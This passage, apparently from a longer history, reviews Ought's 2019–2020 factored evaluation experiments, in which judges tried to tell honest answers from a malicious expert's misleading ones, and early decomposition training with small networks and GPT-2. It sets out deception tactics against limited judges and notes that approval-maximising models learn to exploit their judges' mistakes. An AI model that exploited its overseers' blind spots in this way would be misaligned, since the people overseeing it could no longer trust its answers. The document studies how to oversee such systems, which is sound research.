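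The remaining reason concerned training. Factored generation gives a model examples to copy, and a model that can't copy them exactly needs a measure of which departures are harmless. If the tree's answer is "The road is not safe in winter," a copy that drops "not" differs by one word but could kill someone, while a correct paraphrase may share no words with the original. Christiano argued in *Against mimicry* that when a system can't fully meet a goal, the outcome depends on how it approximates that goal. He thought it sensible to fall back on maximising a score, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. Factored evaluation supplies such a score. Ought asked its audience to imagine the two answers as samples from a language model, with the judge's choice as the reward.

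A model trained to maximise the judges' approval will also learn to exploit any of their mistakes it finds, whereas a model trained to imitate only picks up the mistakes in its examples. Christiano wanted to keep working on imitation partly because of the problems with maximisation. Ought presented the switch to maximisation as the better direction "for now" and expected finished systems to use both methods or a mixture of them.

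### The rules of the game

In the game that Ought described, the root question was what a critic for Pitchfork, an online music magazine, thought of the album under review. Two participants, the experts, read the whole review. One gives an honest answer, and the other, the malicious expert, gives a wrong answer that sounds plausible. The judge may read at most 650 characters, or roughly 110 words, which is never enough for the whole review. The game then goes like this:

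1. The judge reads the root question and the two answers.
2. A judge who can't yet decide puts a question to the experts, and may ask up to six questions before choosing.
3. Each of those questions starts a new game. Both experts answer it, one of them honestly, and a different judge decides which answer to accept, with the same limits and the same right to ask.
4. The accepted answers go back up to the judge who asked, who uses them to choose.
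5. The questions stop wherever a judge can choose without asking anything further.

The experts choose which passages to quote, but the quotations and their positions are always accurate. Without this guarantee, two experts could contradict each other indefinitely and the judge would have nothing to check. An expert can still quote misleadingly. If a reviewer wrote that the singer "clearly believes she has made a masterpiece", the malicious expert could quote only the last three words, and the honest expert would have to use some of the judge's 650 characters to show the rest of the sentence.

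In a June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller showed how a game might unfold, using a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. The root question is whether the project could have worked. One expert answers that the approach had fundamental problems, and the other that it would have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both answers sound reasonable to someone who has never heard of the project.

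The judge asks for the best argument for preferring one answer to the other, and is told that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from the same material, which seems to favour the plan. The judge then asks how strong that argument is. A second judge, who sees only this question, has to choose between "It's a strong argument" and a reply that some claims refute it. A judge further down has to decide whether the programme's makers doubted that the idea would work at full scale. One expert quotes a passage about the material being bulletproof, and the other quotes a passage reporting that the makers built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. A judge can settle this question without knowing anything else about Habakkuk, and the choice counts against the plan as the answers are passed back up to the earlier judges.

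Stuhlmüller meant this example to illustrate the mechanism, and it is a fairly easy case because one sentence in the article directly answers the bottom question. An album review may instead convey its verdict through tone over several paragraphs, in which case no short quotation can capture it.

### What a win for the honest expert would show

Stuhlmüller told an audience member that Ought rewarded the malicious expert for fooling the judge, but only told the honest expert to be accurate and relied on people to do the right thing. Ought planned to reward both in the long term. The experiments therefore tested whether judges could pick out honest answers. The effect of payments on the experts' honesty would follow from that, but the experiments didn't test it.

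The link is simple. Let p be the probability that the judge picks the honest answer over the best available lie, and pay an expert one point whenever the judge picks theirs. Against an honest rival, another honest expert wins about half the time, and a liar wins with probability 1 − p. Lying therefore pays less whenever

$$1 - p < \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In principle, judges who do slightly better than chance are enough to favour honesty. But they must do so against the best lie anyone could construct, and the contractors who played the malicious expert may not have found it. Ought therefore set a stricter test, requiring judges to choose the honest answer consistently, even when the malicious expert was very strong or had many advantages.

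The gap between judge and expert was also artificial. A judge who can read only 110 words of a music review lacks information, but would understand the whole review if allowed to read it. Someone judging a claim in physics may also lack the concepts needed to understand it. Ought planned to widen the gap in stages, from experts who had read a book to experts who could use Google, and finally to specialists whose ideas a judge could not learn in any reasonable time. In 2019 it used only questions with an agreed right answer, but it wanted to move on to questions about what a person should do, which don't have one.

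### Christiano's case for the experiments

In July 2019 Christiano, who donated to Ought and sat on its board, explained why he thought its work was among the most promising in AI alignment. He argued that developers train machine-learning systems by adjusting them to score well on something measurable, so even if training goes as intended, the resulting system behaves like an expert who works for the score. People therefore need a score that makes such an expert reveal what it knows, and he thought paid human experts were a close enough analogy to start looking for one. He could imagine AI systems one day replacing the participants in Ought's game.

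He also wanted factored evaluation to work well at scale with people before any AI system was powerful enough to take part. He expected to learn enough along the way to revise the scheme heavily or drop it, and thought it better to do this while there was still room for error.

Christiano was more confident that delegation is a real problem than that the current picture of AI alignment was right. He pointed out that it is easier to hire someone to run a conference that gets high ratings than one that helps people achieve what they came for. One reader asked whether economists had already solved this, since they have studied for decades how to pay people who know more than their employers. Christiano replied that their models usually assume the employer can see the outcome, at least partly or at some cost, and that he knew of little beyond negative results for cases where nobody can. Institutions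 manage today because they have experts they trust, managers who can follow an expert's explanation, or outcomes they can observe.

This is a good argument for testing whether factored evaluation works, even if it turns out not to, provided the experiments can answer the question. In his June talk, Stuhlmüller said that it had taken about six months of trial and error to reach the current design, and that he hoped for "relatively conclusive evidence" on limited sets of questions within about a year.

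### Sixty participants and an unfinished tree

By October 2019, according to Ought, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week on the experiments. That was three times the hours of all seven Mosaic sessions combined, and at $25 an hour it cost about $3,750 a week. So many people applied after Christiano's post that Ought temporarily took the advertisement down. But participants averaged only about two and a half hours a week, whereas Ought had asked for 5 to 20 hours a week over several months because it expected them to need time to become good.

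Ought concluded that it had not yet shown factored evaluation to work reliably, even for reading comprehension. It did not report how often judges chose the honest answer, so it is unknown how far the experiments fell short.

One reason is that games did not always end. In what Ought called an extreme example, a tree ran for more than two months without anyone choosing an answer to the root question. By then 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments and asked 42 subquestions. If every judge uses all six questions, a tree reaches 42 subquestions in only two levels (6 + 36).

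Work on other trees explains some of the two months, but waiting must have played a large part too. At half an hour per assignment, which is a guess, 195 assignments take about 98 hours, less than the whole pool worked in a week. But a judge reacting to an answer has to wait until the experts have replied and another judge, who may also have asked questions, has chosen. Twenty-two people who log in at different times of day can't do this quickly. They also worked on about nine assignments each, so many of them must have seen several parts of the same tree, as in the Mosaic sessions.

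Mistakes were the other obstacle. However skilled they were, participants sometimes misread a question or a passage and accepted the wrong answer. In a large tree this matters a great deal. If each of the 43 judges in a tree with 42 subquestions has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly, the chance that none of them slips is

$$0.9^{43} \approx 0.01,$$

and even judges who are right 99 times in 100 get through without a slip only about 65 per cent of the time. A judge may notice that one subanswer doesn't fit the others, so a slip needn't ruin the whole tree. But the malicious expert gets a fresh chance at every question, and Ought did not want that expert to win because somebody had made an avoidable error. It began to look into ensembling, giving the same step to several people and letting them vote, which makes each step more reliable and each tree more expensive.

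### Strategies that did not emerge

Ought had set up the experiments as a game because it expected players who wanted to win to discover good ways of asking questions. Some interesting tactics did appear, but many of them relied on the particular rules or on the habits of Pitchfork reviewers, and Ought wanted strategies that would carry over to open-ended questions. It decided that a few people would have to work on the problem with full concentration, ideally people who knew some probability and logic. Four approaches had taken shape by October:

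- In Claim Validation, the judge splits each answer into separate claims and has the experts give evidence for each one and argue about whose evidence is better.
- In Malicious Credences, the experts state how probable it is that each answer is the better one, say which parts are likely to mislead, and offer the evidence that should most change the judge's mind.
- A strategy from Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, has the judge always ask the experts which procedure to use for choosing between the answers, and then follow it.
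- In Factored Justification, each expert writes out a complete argument in a standard format at the start, with claims resting on smaller claims, and the judges check the two arguments.

All four require more of the experts and rely less on the judge's ingenuity. This makes sense when the experts know more than the judge, but one of the experts is lying. The malicious expert will also propose a procedure, for instance, and choosing between two procedures may be no easier than choosing between two opinions of an album. A liar's stated probabilities are useful only if the judges can catch false ones. Ought thought none of the four was sufficient alone, but that each contained something worth developing.

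### Most Interesting Branch

To get trees finished, Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The honest and malicious experts agree to explore a single path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers for everything off that path. If every judge asks six questions and the tree has three levels below the root, the full game has 259 judges and the single path has four. If each judge is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance that none makes a mistake rises from almost zero to about 66 per cent. But a judge on the path has no independently checked answers from other branches that might reveal a mistake further down.

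Ought's rule assumes that the honest expert can find the branch where the malicious answer breaks down and steer the game there. It also assumes that such a branch exists. A wrong answer that rests on one false claim about the review is easy to defeat, because the honest expert can concede everything else and win on that claim. But the malicious expert might build an answer from 20 small exaggerations, none serious enough to lose the game on its own. The honest expert would then have to concede 19 of them to contest one, and a judge who saw only that one might reasonably let it pass.

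A result from this game would therefore depend on both the experts' ability to find the weak point and the judges' ability to recognise it. If the honest expert lost, the experimenters would still have to work out whether the expert or the judge had failed. Ought did not report how often honest experts won under the rule.

Ought planned to leave less to the players in the following months. Its staff would devise the strategies and test them on single-layer trees before trying deeper ones, and a board of ten academics would advise on experimental design. Mosaic was awkward for this because Zak Miller and others had built it for factored generation, and work had begun on a replacement, Mosaic2, that could also run evaluation games and debates. Ought stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, about half a year after Stuhlmüller's talk. For the last one, published in January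 (Ought, 2020), it dropped the back-and-forth questioning. Experts wrote short arguments about film reviews in advance, and each judge checked a single step.

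## Checking arguments one step at a time: the film-review experiment of 2020

The experts in the film-review experiment wrote out each argument before the judging began, so no judge had to wait for a reply. The trees were small enough to finish, and Ought could report how often the judges were right, which it had not done for the Pitchfork games.

### What the experts wrote and what each judge saw

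The reviews came from the website of the American film critic Roger Ebert, though other critics wrote some of them. An expert, in this case a member of Ought's staff, read a whole review and wrote a root claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or that it was false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.

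The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, by building a claim tree, in which subclaims supported the root claim and quotes from the review supported each subclaim. Another expert who had also read the review attacked each step using only quotes from it, with no added explanation. These rebuttal quotes might show that a subclaim had no basis in the text or that the first expert had quoted out of context.

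In one tree, which Ought described in simplified form, the root claim was that the critic was glad a film's political statement had reached audiences worldwide although China had banned the film. It had four subclaims:

- The critic emphasises what the film says politically about the interpretation of Chinese history.
- The critic emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The critic describes the film's politically charged reception.
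- The critic is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

This tree has five steps to check, one for each subclaim and one for the move from the subclaims to the root claim. A judge checking a subclaim saw only that subclaim, its quotes and the rebuttals, and had to say how likely it was to be true "given these quotes". A judge checking the top step saw the root claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and had to assume all the subclaims were true. No judge saw the whole argument or the review, whereas in debate, a related proposal from OpenAI, a judge usually reads the whole exchange before naming a winner.

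Ought made three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with supporting and rebuttal quotes. At depth 2, they also saw the layer of subclaims.

### From credences to a verdict

Each judge gave a credence, a probability from 0 to 100 per cent that the claim was true, and wrote a short explanation. At least four people judged each step, and Ought ensembled their answers by choosing a percentile and taking the credence at that point in the ranking. For credences of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent, three quarters of the way from 10 to 20. A low percentile gives sceptical judges more weight than an average would.

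Ought then compared the combined credence with a threshold. If *Pₙ(s)* is the *n*-th percentile of the credences for step *s*, and *t* is the threshold, Ought counted the root claim as true when

$$\min_{s} P_n(s) > t,$$

that is, when even the weakest step in the tree cleared the threshold. One weak step was enough to make the whole claim count as false.

This weakest-link rule suits an argument that needs all of its steps. It also suited Ought, which cared most about avoiding false positives, where judges accept a false claim. But under this rule a bad argument counts as proof that the claim is false, so a true claim with one clumsy subclaim fails. Larger trees have more chances to fail.

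### Ten true claims accepted and one false one

Ought built trees for 51 reviews and analysed the 49 trees that had at least four judgments on every step. Experts considered 24 of the root claims true and 25 false. Judges made 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. The trees had 207 steps at depth 2, or about 4.2 each.

The depth-0 judgments tested whether participants could guess the answers from general knowledge, and they could not. The median credence was 50 per cent for both true and false claims. When participants had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right, which is a little worse than guessing at random but within the range of chance.

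For each depth, Ought then looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80 per cent.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Best-fitting threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
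| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The counts for the two shallower depths add up to 51 trees, although Ought said that it had restricted the analysis to 49. At depth 2 the three standard measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{10}{10+1} = 0.91, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{10}{10+14} = 0.42, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{10+24}{49} = 0.69.$$

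The depth-2 trees almost never accepted a false claim, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones, so their recall, the share of true claims accepted, was below 0.5. Calling every claim false would have been right for 25 of the 49 claims, an accuracy of 0.51.

The verdicts carry some information about which claims were true. If they were unrelated to the truth, at least ten of the 11 accepted claims would be true only about once in 570 tries. That figure overstates the evidence because it ignores the search for the best settings. But the same search on the bare claims, where judges had no other information, produced only two accepted claims and an accuracy of 0.55, so tuning the settings alone probably did not produce the whole effect. Ought's claim that judges who see one step can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones seems fair.

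The recall of 0.42 is more worrying for larger trees. If every step in a true claim's tree passed independently and at the same rate, that rate would have to be about 81 per cent, since 0.813 to the power of 4.2 is 0.42. Ought hoped eventually to show that trees of depth 5 could settle a wider range of claims than trees of depth 2. A depth-5 tree that branched as these did would have about 156 steps, and each step would have to pass 99.4 per cent of the time for the tree to accept the same share of true claims. Lowering the threshold would save some true claims, but would also make it easier for false claims to pass. At 7.5 judgments per step, one depth-5 tree would need about 1,170 judgments, three quarters of the number Ought collected for all its depth-2 trees.

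### How much depended on the settings

Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. It had set a threshold beforehand on the basis of earlier work, but decided that the new setup was too different for the comparison to help. Its own figures show how much the choice matters. These are four ways of reading the same depth-2 judgments:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
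|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

A 25th percentile and a 50 per cent threshold look like settings a careful person might have picked in advance, and they accept two false claims for every three true ones. Across all settings, Ought found few combinations with high precision and accuracy.

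The winning combination is also odd. With seven or eight credences per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest, so the rule accepts a claim only if every judge on every step gives a credence above about 23 per cent. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments on average, and any one of them could get the claim rejected, even though Ought had introduced ensembling to smooth out individual slips. The number of judgments per step also varied, and a step with more judges is more likely to get one very low credence, whatever its merits. The best settings for depth 1 were quite different (the 30th percentile and a threshold of 69 per cent), which is another hint that Ought had fitted the settings to chance features of a small sample.

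Low credences were useful because judges tended to believe what they read. The average credence was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when the expert who wrote the claim thought it false. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, although they had all read the same few lines. Some true claims received a high credence from nearly every judge, but judges never agreed as closely that a false claim was false.

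True and false claims differed most clearly in how often their trees contained a very weak step. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the credences, nine of the 25 trees for false claims had a step below 25 per cent, against one of the 24 trees for true claims. Using 25 per cent as the threshold would reject ten claims, nine of them false, and accept the other 39, 16 of them false, for an accuracy of 0.65. Rejection by these judges would be strong evidence that a claim was false, but acceptance would be very weak evidence that it was true, which is the reverse of what Ought wanted from the method.

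Ought said that its results do not show whether depths 1 and 2 differ significantly, and gave no error margins. Applying the Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, to Ought's counts gives rough 95 per cent intervals of 51 to 76 per cent accuracy at depth 1 and 55 to 80 per cent at depth 2. These intervals largely overlap, and they don't account for the choice of settings. If the true accuracies were 65 and 69 per cent, an experiment would need roughly 2,200 trees at each depth to have a good chance of detecting the difference, more than 40 times as many as Ought had.

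This comparison matters more than the comparison with guessing, because it tests whether dividing an argument among people who see only their own part makes better judgment possible. At depth 1, a single judge reads a claim with some quotes for and against it and decides, so nothing has been divided. The experiment could not detect any benefit from adding a second layer.

### A false claim that got through

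To understand the errors, Ought read the trees that its judges got wrong at the 25th percentile and a 50 per cent threshold. It counted nine false positives and 12 false negatives.

One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The expert supported it with two short quotes from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Both quotes seem to describe teenagers, but the critic meant immature adults. The film is about an anarchist cell that takes revenge on corporations.

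Ought wrote this pattern in terms of probabilities. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* the quote and *t* the text of the whole review. Then

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

The quote makes the claim likely, but the rest of the review makes it very unlikely. The rebutter has to show this with a passage of up to 200 characters. In some trees 300 characters would have been enough. In others the relevant facts were scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. The review of the activist film calls the group's medic a Stanford-trained former aid worker, which easily fits the limit but shows only that one member is an adult. It also mentions a "den mother" and a mutual attraction between the group's leader and a former FBI agent. Each detail is weak evidence of age, but together they make it very unlikely that this is a school group.

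A deeper tree could fix this error if the extra depth went under the rebuttal. Another layer of support beneath the false claim would only give the expert more misleading quotes to use. The rebutter needs to be able to write "The members are adults" and support it with three or four quotes, which different judges could check. Ought proposed making each rebuttal a claim with its own quotes and its own rebuttal.

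Judges wrongly accepted the claim about the film banned in China for a different reason. The critic was excited that the film's artistic treatment of history was spreading. None of the four subclaims addressed whether the critic was glad about the political statement in particular, but they sounded so close to the root claim that judges did not notice the gap. The rebutter could not point it out, because no quote from a review shows that something is missing from an argument about the review. Ought attributed eight of the nine false positives to missing evidence of this kind and eight to overcomplicated steps (most trees had both problems). Letting the rebutter write one sentence of explanation would help more here than adding another layer. It would also make the judge's task easier, since checking a gap that someone has pointed out takes less skill than finding it.

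### A true claim that got lost

Judges also rejected true claims because the evidence was indirect. Ought gives the example of a paragraph from a review of a film about a woman called Ruth, who puts up with one petty insult after another until she snaps. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a pickup truck blows smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger in a bar spoils the plot of her book. The reviewer never says in the paragraph that the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is plainly warm. It is more than 700 characters long, so a judge limited to 200 characters of quotes could see about a quarter of it.

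Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, and they might. For each incident, an expert could write a subclaim that the critic describes it with sympathy for Ruth, and different judges could check each subclaim against its sentence. The judge at the top would still have the hard part, which is deciding whether several sympathetic descriptions add up to approval of the film, since a critic can sympathise with a character in a bad film. That judge would never read the prose that makes the case.

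The weakest-link rule makes this harder still, because one weak step fails the whole tree. Suppose each of five hints multiplies the odds that the critic liked the film by 1.5. Starting from even odds, each hint alone brings the probability to 60 per cent, and all five together bring it to 88 per cent. A judge who rates one hint as an argument for the whole claim will correctly call it weak, and the tree fails. The expert can avoid this by claiming so little at each step that every subclaim is almost certainly true, but then the judge has to weigh all the evidence at the top step. A deeper tree solves this only if a short summary can convey the effect of the paragraph. Ought counted indirect or ambiguous evidence as a reason for six of the 12 false negatives, and described some of these as fundamental limitations of factored evaluation "with small trees". Ought would have needed to test larger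 trees to find out whether they have the same limitations.

Later in the review, the critic says outright that the film is worth seeing. Ought did not quote the root claim with its example, but if the claim was only that the critic recommends the film, the expert could have won with that sentence. Experts' errors in writing claims, subclaims or quotes contributed substantially to eight of the 12 false negatives. Those eight cases are weak evidence about whether judging can be split up, because a single judge would probably have rejected the same badly written arguments.

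### What Ought admitted, and what remained open

Ought listed the experiment's weaknesses in an appendix and asked readers to interpret the results cautiously. The most serious weakness was how the claims were chosen. The person who wrote each root claim also wrote its tree, and was told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. These writers were Ought employees who understood the purpose of the experiment. Because the trees were small, the claims also had to stay close to the text. Ought therefore did not believe that the results applied to a broad range of claims. It was somewhat reassured that performance was still ambiguous, which suggests that nobody had stumbled on an especially convenient set of claims. But this also means that the method did not clearly work even on claims chosen to suit it.

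Other flaws made the comparison between depths hard to interpret. A depth-1 judge saw up to 200 characters of quotes and 200 of rebuttals, while the judge at the top of a depth-2 tree saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals. Some of the extra text was uninformative standard wording, but any benefit from the second layer could still have come partly from letting one person read more. Ought also changed the judges' instructions slightly during data collection, though it did not think this had affected the results. It had not checked whether its experts were worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones. If they were, their false claims would have been easier to catch than a skilled liar's.

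Many participants judged several steps of the same tree because the pool was small. Ought tried to schedule them on different trees, asked whether they had already seen related material, and excluded their judgments if they had. It also never showed the same participant both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. These precautions were stricter than those in the Mosaic sessions, but they relied partly on participants recognising when earlier reading had influenced them.

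As in the Pitchfork games, the judges lacked only the text, so the experiment didn't test how well they could evaluate arguments in a field they didn't know. Four steps are also too few for an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. Such arguments became the main worry in OpenAI's experiments with human debaters.

The researchers concluded that the method was brittle "in its current form", and that more kinds of evidence, larger trees and better guidelines for participants should improve it. They also suggested starting again with simpler material, such as arguments about arithmetic, because the judges disagreed so much that they may not have understood the task. Evans (2020) announced the findings on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, a regular commenter there, later replied that the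 findings did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the promised further experiments, which he could not find.

His question is hard to answer from the data, because either a bad task or a bad idea would make judges disagree. Stuhlmüller, who posts as stuhlmueller on the Effective Altruism Forum, later raised the same difficulty about the negative results of experiments on debates of one or two turns. He wondered how much those results were intrinsic to supervision by people who see little of the context, and how much they came from particular choices about how people could interact with the models.

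## Training models on decomposed tasks: OpenAI and Ought, 2018 to 2021

People did the work in all of Ought's trees, so those experiments could not show whether a model would learn from one. Three projects between 2018 and 2021 trained models on decomposed tasks. OpenAI trained small networks on toy problems in 2018, Ought trained the language model GPT-2 to split questions in 2019, and OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels in 2021.

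The projects differ most in whether a programmer or the model decided how to split the task. In a supplied decomposition, a programmer fixes the split in advance, for example "summarise each chapter, then summarise the summaries". In a model-chosen decomposition, the model has to work out which subquestions would help with a question it has never seen. Open-ended questions eventually need model-chosen decompositions, because nobody can write one rule that splits every question about economic policy, and paying a person to split each one would cost too much. Only Ought's project asked a model to split questions that no fixed rule covered, and GPT-2 was bad at it.

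### Four processes and five toy problems

Christiano and colleagues did not run amplification and distillation in separate rounds. They ran four processes at the same time, in which H splits questions as before, X is the model in training, and H′ is the second model, which learns to imitate H:

1. Draw a question Q. H consults X on k subquestions and gives a final answer A. Store the whole transcript, (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
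2. Train H′ on the stored transcripts to predict each subquestion and the final answer.
3. Draw many more questions, let H′ take the part of H, and store each question with its final answer.
4. Train X on these pairs to give the answer directly from the question.

X's answers start out random and improve, so H′ keeps receiving kinds of answers for which it has no examples of H's behavior. The first two processes therefore have to continue for as long as X is learning. To make these answers more stable, the researchers gave H′ answers from a running average of recent versions of X.

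X gets no correct answers to copy. The only outside facts come from "primitive questions", small questions about the problem's data that always get an immediate, correct answer. The researchers tried the method on five problems, each with its own rule for splitting questions.

| Problem | Question | Supplied split | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is item x after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Do half the rounds, then the other half | 7,000 |
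| Sequential assignments | What is the value of variable x? | Look up its definition and evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing x? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
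| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y in a network? | Find the first step and ask again from there | 24,000 |

Permutation powering is the easiest to follow by hand. Let σ(x) be the place to which the shuffle moves item x, and σᵏ(x) its place after k shuffles. The rule is

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

Take eight items, the smallest size in training, and a shuffle that moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 to 1, while 4, 6 and 8 change places among themselves. The question is where item 1 ends up after 13 shuffles. Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, H asks:

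- "What is σ⁶(1)?" X answers 3.
- "What is σ⁶(3)?" X answers 5.
- "What is σ(5)?" This is a primitive question, and the answer is 2.

H correctly replies that item 1 ends up at 2, though H has seen only one move of the shuffle. H needed the first answer to write the second subquestion, so the work has to happen in sequence.

At the start, X can't answer questions about six shuffles (σ⁶), but H can work out two or three shuffles from primitive questions alone. Once X has learned those, H (or H′) can use its help to work out four to seven shuffles, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63. By the end, X answers a question about 63 shuffles directly, whereas following the rule down to primitive questions would take 63 look-ups.

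Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly at each level of the tree because errors accumulated, but the method still worked.

They compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, which trains the same kind of network on correct answers. Amplification took at most modestly more training steps. It used about twice the computation per question because H′ and X had to produce the answers X learned from. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed none and called on H between 6,000 and 24,000 times. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the goal as matching supervised learning with less information, and the method achieved this on these problems.

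### What the toy problems took for granted

The experiments tested whether a model, X, could learn from answers it had helped to produce. X could have settled on confident nonsense, but it didn't. A network also learned to answer in one step questions that would otherwise take a large tree of subquestions.

The researchers specified how to split each problem by writing H as a program, and H′ learned to reproduce that program's decisions. H′ was a network that wrote subquestions, but it had only one rule to copy for each problem. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) pointed out that the researchers trained a new model for each problem, and that each problem broke down into smaller cases of itself. By contrast, a question about transit systems breaks down into questions about cost, noise and commuting habits, which have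 little in common.

Some of the supplied splits were also clever. Whoever wrote the rule for finding the first step on the shortest path from x to y had to understand shortest paths. H asks X that same question and gets a candidate. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and if both are neighbours of x, H keeps the one that gives the shorter route. This works because X always returns some guess, which H improves slightly, whereas in HCH nobody ever answers a question that is passed on unchanged.

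Christiano and colleagues also chose the training questions so that every subquestion would appear among them reasonably often. They acknowledged that in a realistic setting the designer would have to arrange this, and so would need to foresee the kinds of subquestions people will ask.

Distillation may be harder on other tasks, too. Evans and colleagues gave the example of a model that learns to multiply 384 × 19 by adding 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and splits those products further. A small network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even from correct answers, and in general no model can compress an exponentially large tree into a single call. They thought imperfect distillation could still be valuable, as it is in AlphaZero, which plays Go better than people but not perfectly. Iterated amplification could therefore fail on a harder problem because of distillation, even if every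 split was good.

OpenAI said in its announcement that it planned to use an actual person later, which would introduce complications. Nine months after the announcement, Evans and colleagues knew of no other paper that had implemented the method and no published research aimed at tasks in natural language. They proposed three projects, including one on school mathematics, but were not working on any of them.

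### GPT-2 and the cells of a frog

Meanwhile, Ought had run small tests on ordinary language. William Saunders led them, and Jeff Wu helped fine-tune GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of one task. Ought wanted to check that its work with people stayed relevant to machine learning, and to estimate when models could take over that work.

Ought tested a system built around GPT-2 on Complex Web Questions, a dataset of questions that usually take more than one look-up. The system broke each question into subquestions, looked them up on Google and combined the results. For example, to find what role the actress who played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*, it had to identify the actress before it could look up her role. It answered about 30 per cent of the questions correctly.

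It is hard to tell from this figure how well GPT-2 split the questions. If a question needs a good split, two successful look-ups and a correct combination, a 74 per cent success rate at each of these four steps gives about 30 per cent overall, so many of the splits may have been fine. Ought also did not report how often searching Google for the original question would have led to the right answer, so the result can't show that decomposition helped.

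The other test concerned numerical estimates, and here Ought looked at the splits directly. It started to compile its own questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, or how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a frog less than a centimetre long. A person wrote out the steps in a fixed form:

1. Restate the question as a quantity: the number of cells in the frog.
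2. Name the first thing to find, A1: the volume of the frog.
3. Name the second thing to find, A2: the volume of one of its cells.
4. Say how to combine them: A1 / A2.

If the frog takes up 50 cubic millimetres and a cell 2,000 cubic micrometres (both invented figures), the answer is

$$\frac{50 \times 10^9}{2{,}000} = 25 \text{ million cells}.$$

The split is a good one, because each subquestion is self-contained.

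GPT-2's predictions matched the human steps 15 per cent of the time on questions held back from training. Matching a person's steps is a strict standard, because a different method, such as dividing the weight of the frog by the weight of a cell, would work equally well but not match. Ought did not report how many of the other 85 per cent were also sensible. However, Ought had used the fixed form to make the task easier, after finding that GPT-2 could learn to break down these questions only from highly structured examples.

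Ought took the two results as weak initial evidence that fine-tuning language models on decomposition might be promising, but they are better evidence that models could not yet replace Ought's human participants. A model that reproduced roughly one human step in seven, even in a format designed to help it, could hardly have managed a tree of subtasks in which one bad split near the top spoils everything below. In the same update, Ought wrote that machine-learning systems were "not advanced enough to do open-ended reasoning" and gave this as its reason for working mainly with people.

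Ought's two results are the most direct evidence that this work stalled because the models of the time were too weak. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model and two narrow kinds of question, and Ought reported neither result in any detail. But it concerns the most important step, deciding how to split a question, which a program had done in the toy problems.

### How many examples would it take?

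Ought also wanted to know how many human demonstrations it would need to automate its participants' work. It borrowed a method from Hestness and colleagues, who had shown in 2017 that a model's error often falls with the amount of training data according to a power law. If L is the loss (a measure of the model's error on new examples) and n the number of training examples, then

$$L(n) = a\,n^{-\beta},$$

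and halving the loss always takes the same multiple of the data, k = 2^(1/β). Ought repeated the analysis with models that it trained on small decomposition tasks, including mathematical word problems. It used k to compare ways of writing down the numerical estimates, which is partly how it arrived at the fixed form in the frog example.

Ought published no estimate of the total cost and no value for k, the factor by which the number of demonstrations must grow to halve the loss. The cost depends heavily on k. Suppose that Ought has 1,000 demonstrations, that each takes five minutes, and that the loss must fall to an eighth, which means halving it three times. At $25 an hour, the first 1,000 cost about $2,100. If k is 2, Ought needs 8,000 demonstrations, which cost about $17,000. If k is 10, it needs a million, which cost about $2.1 million. In 2019 Ought was only beginning to measure k.

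### Cutting up a novel

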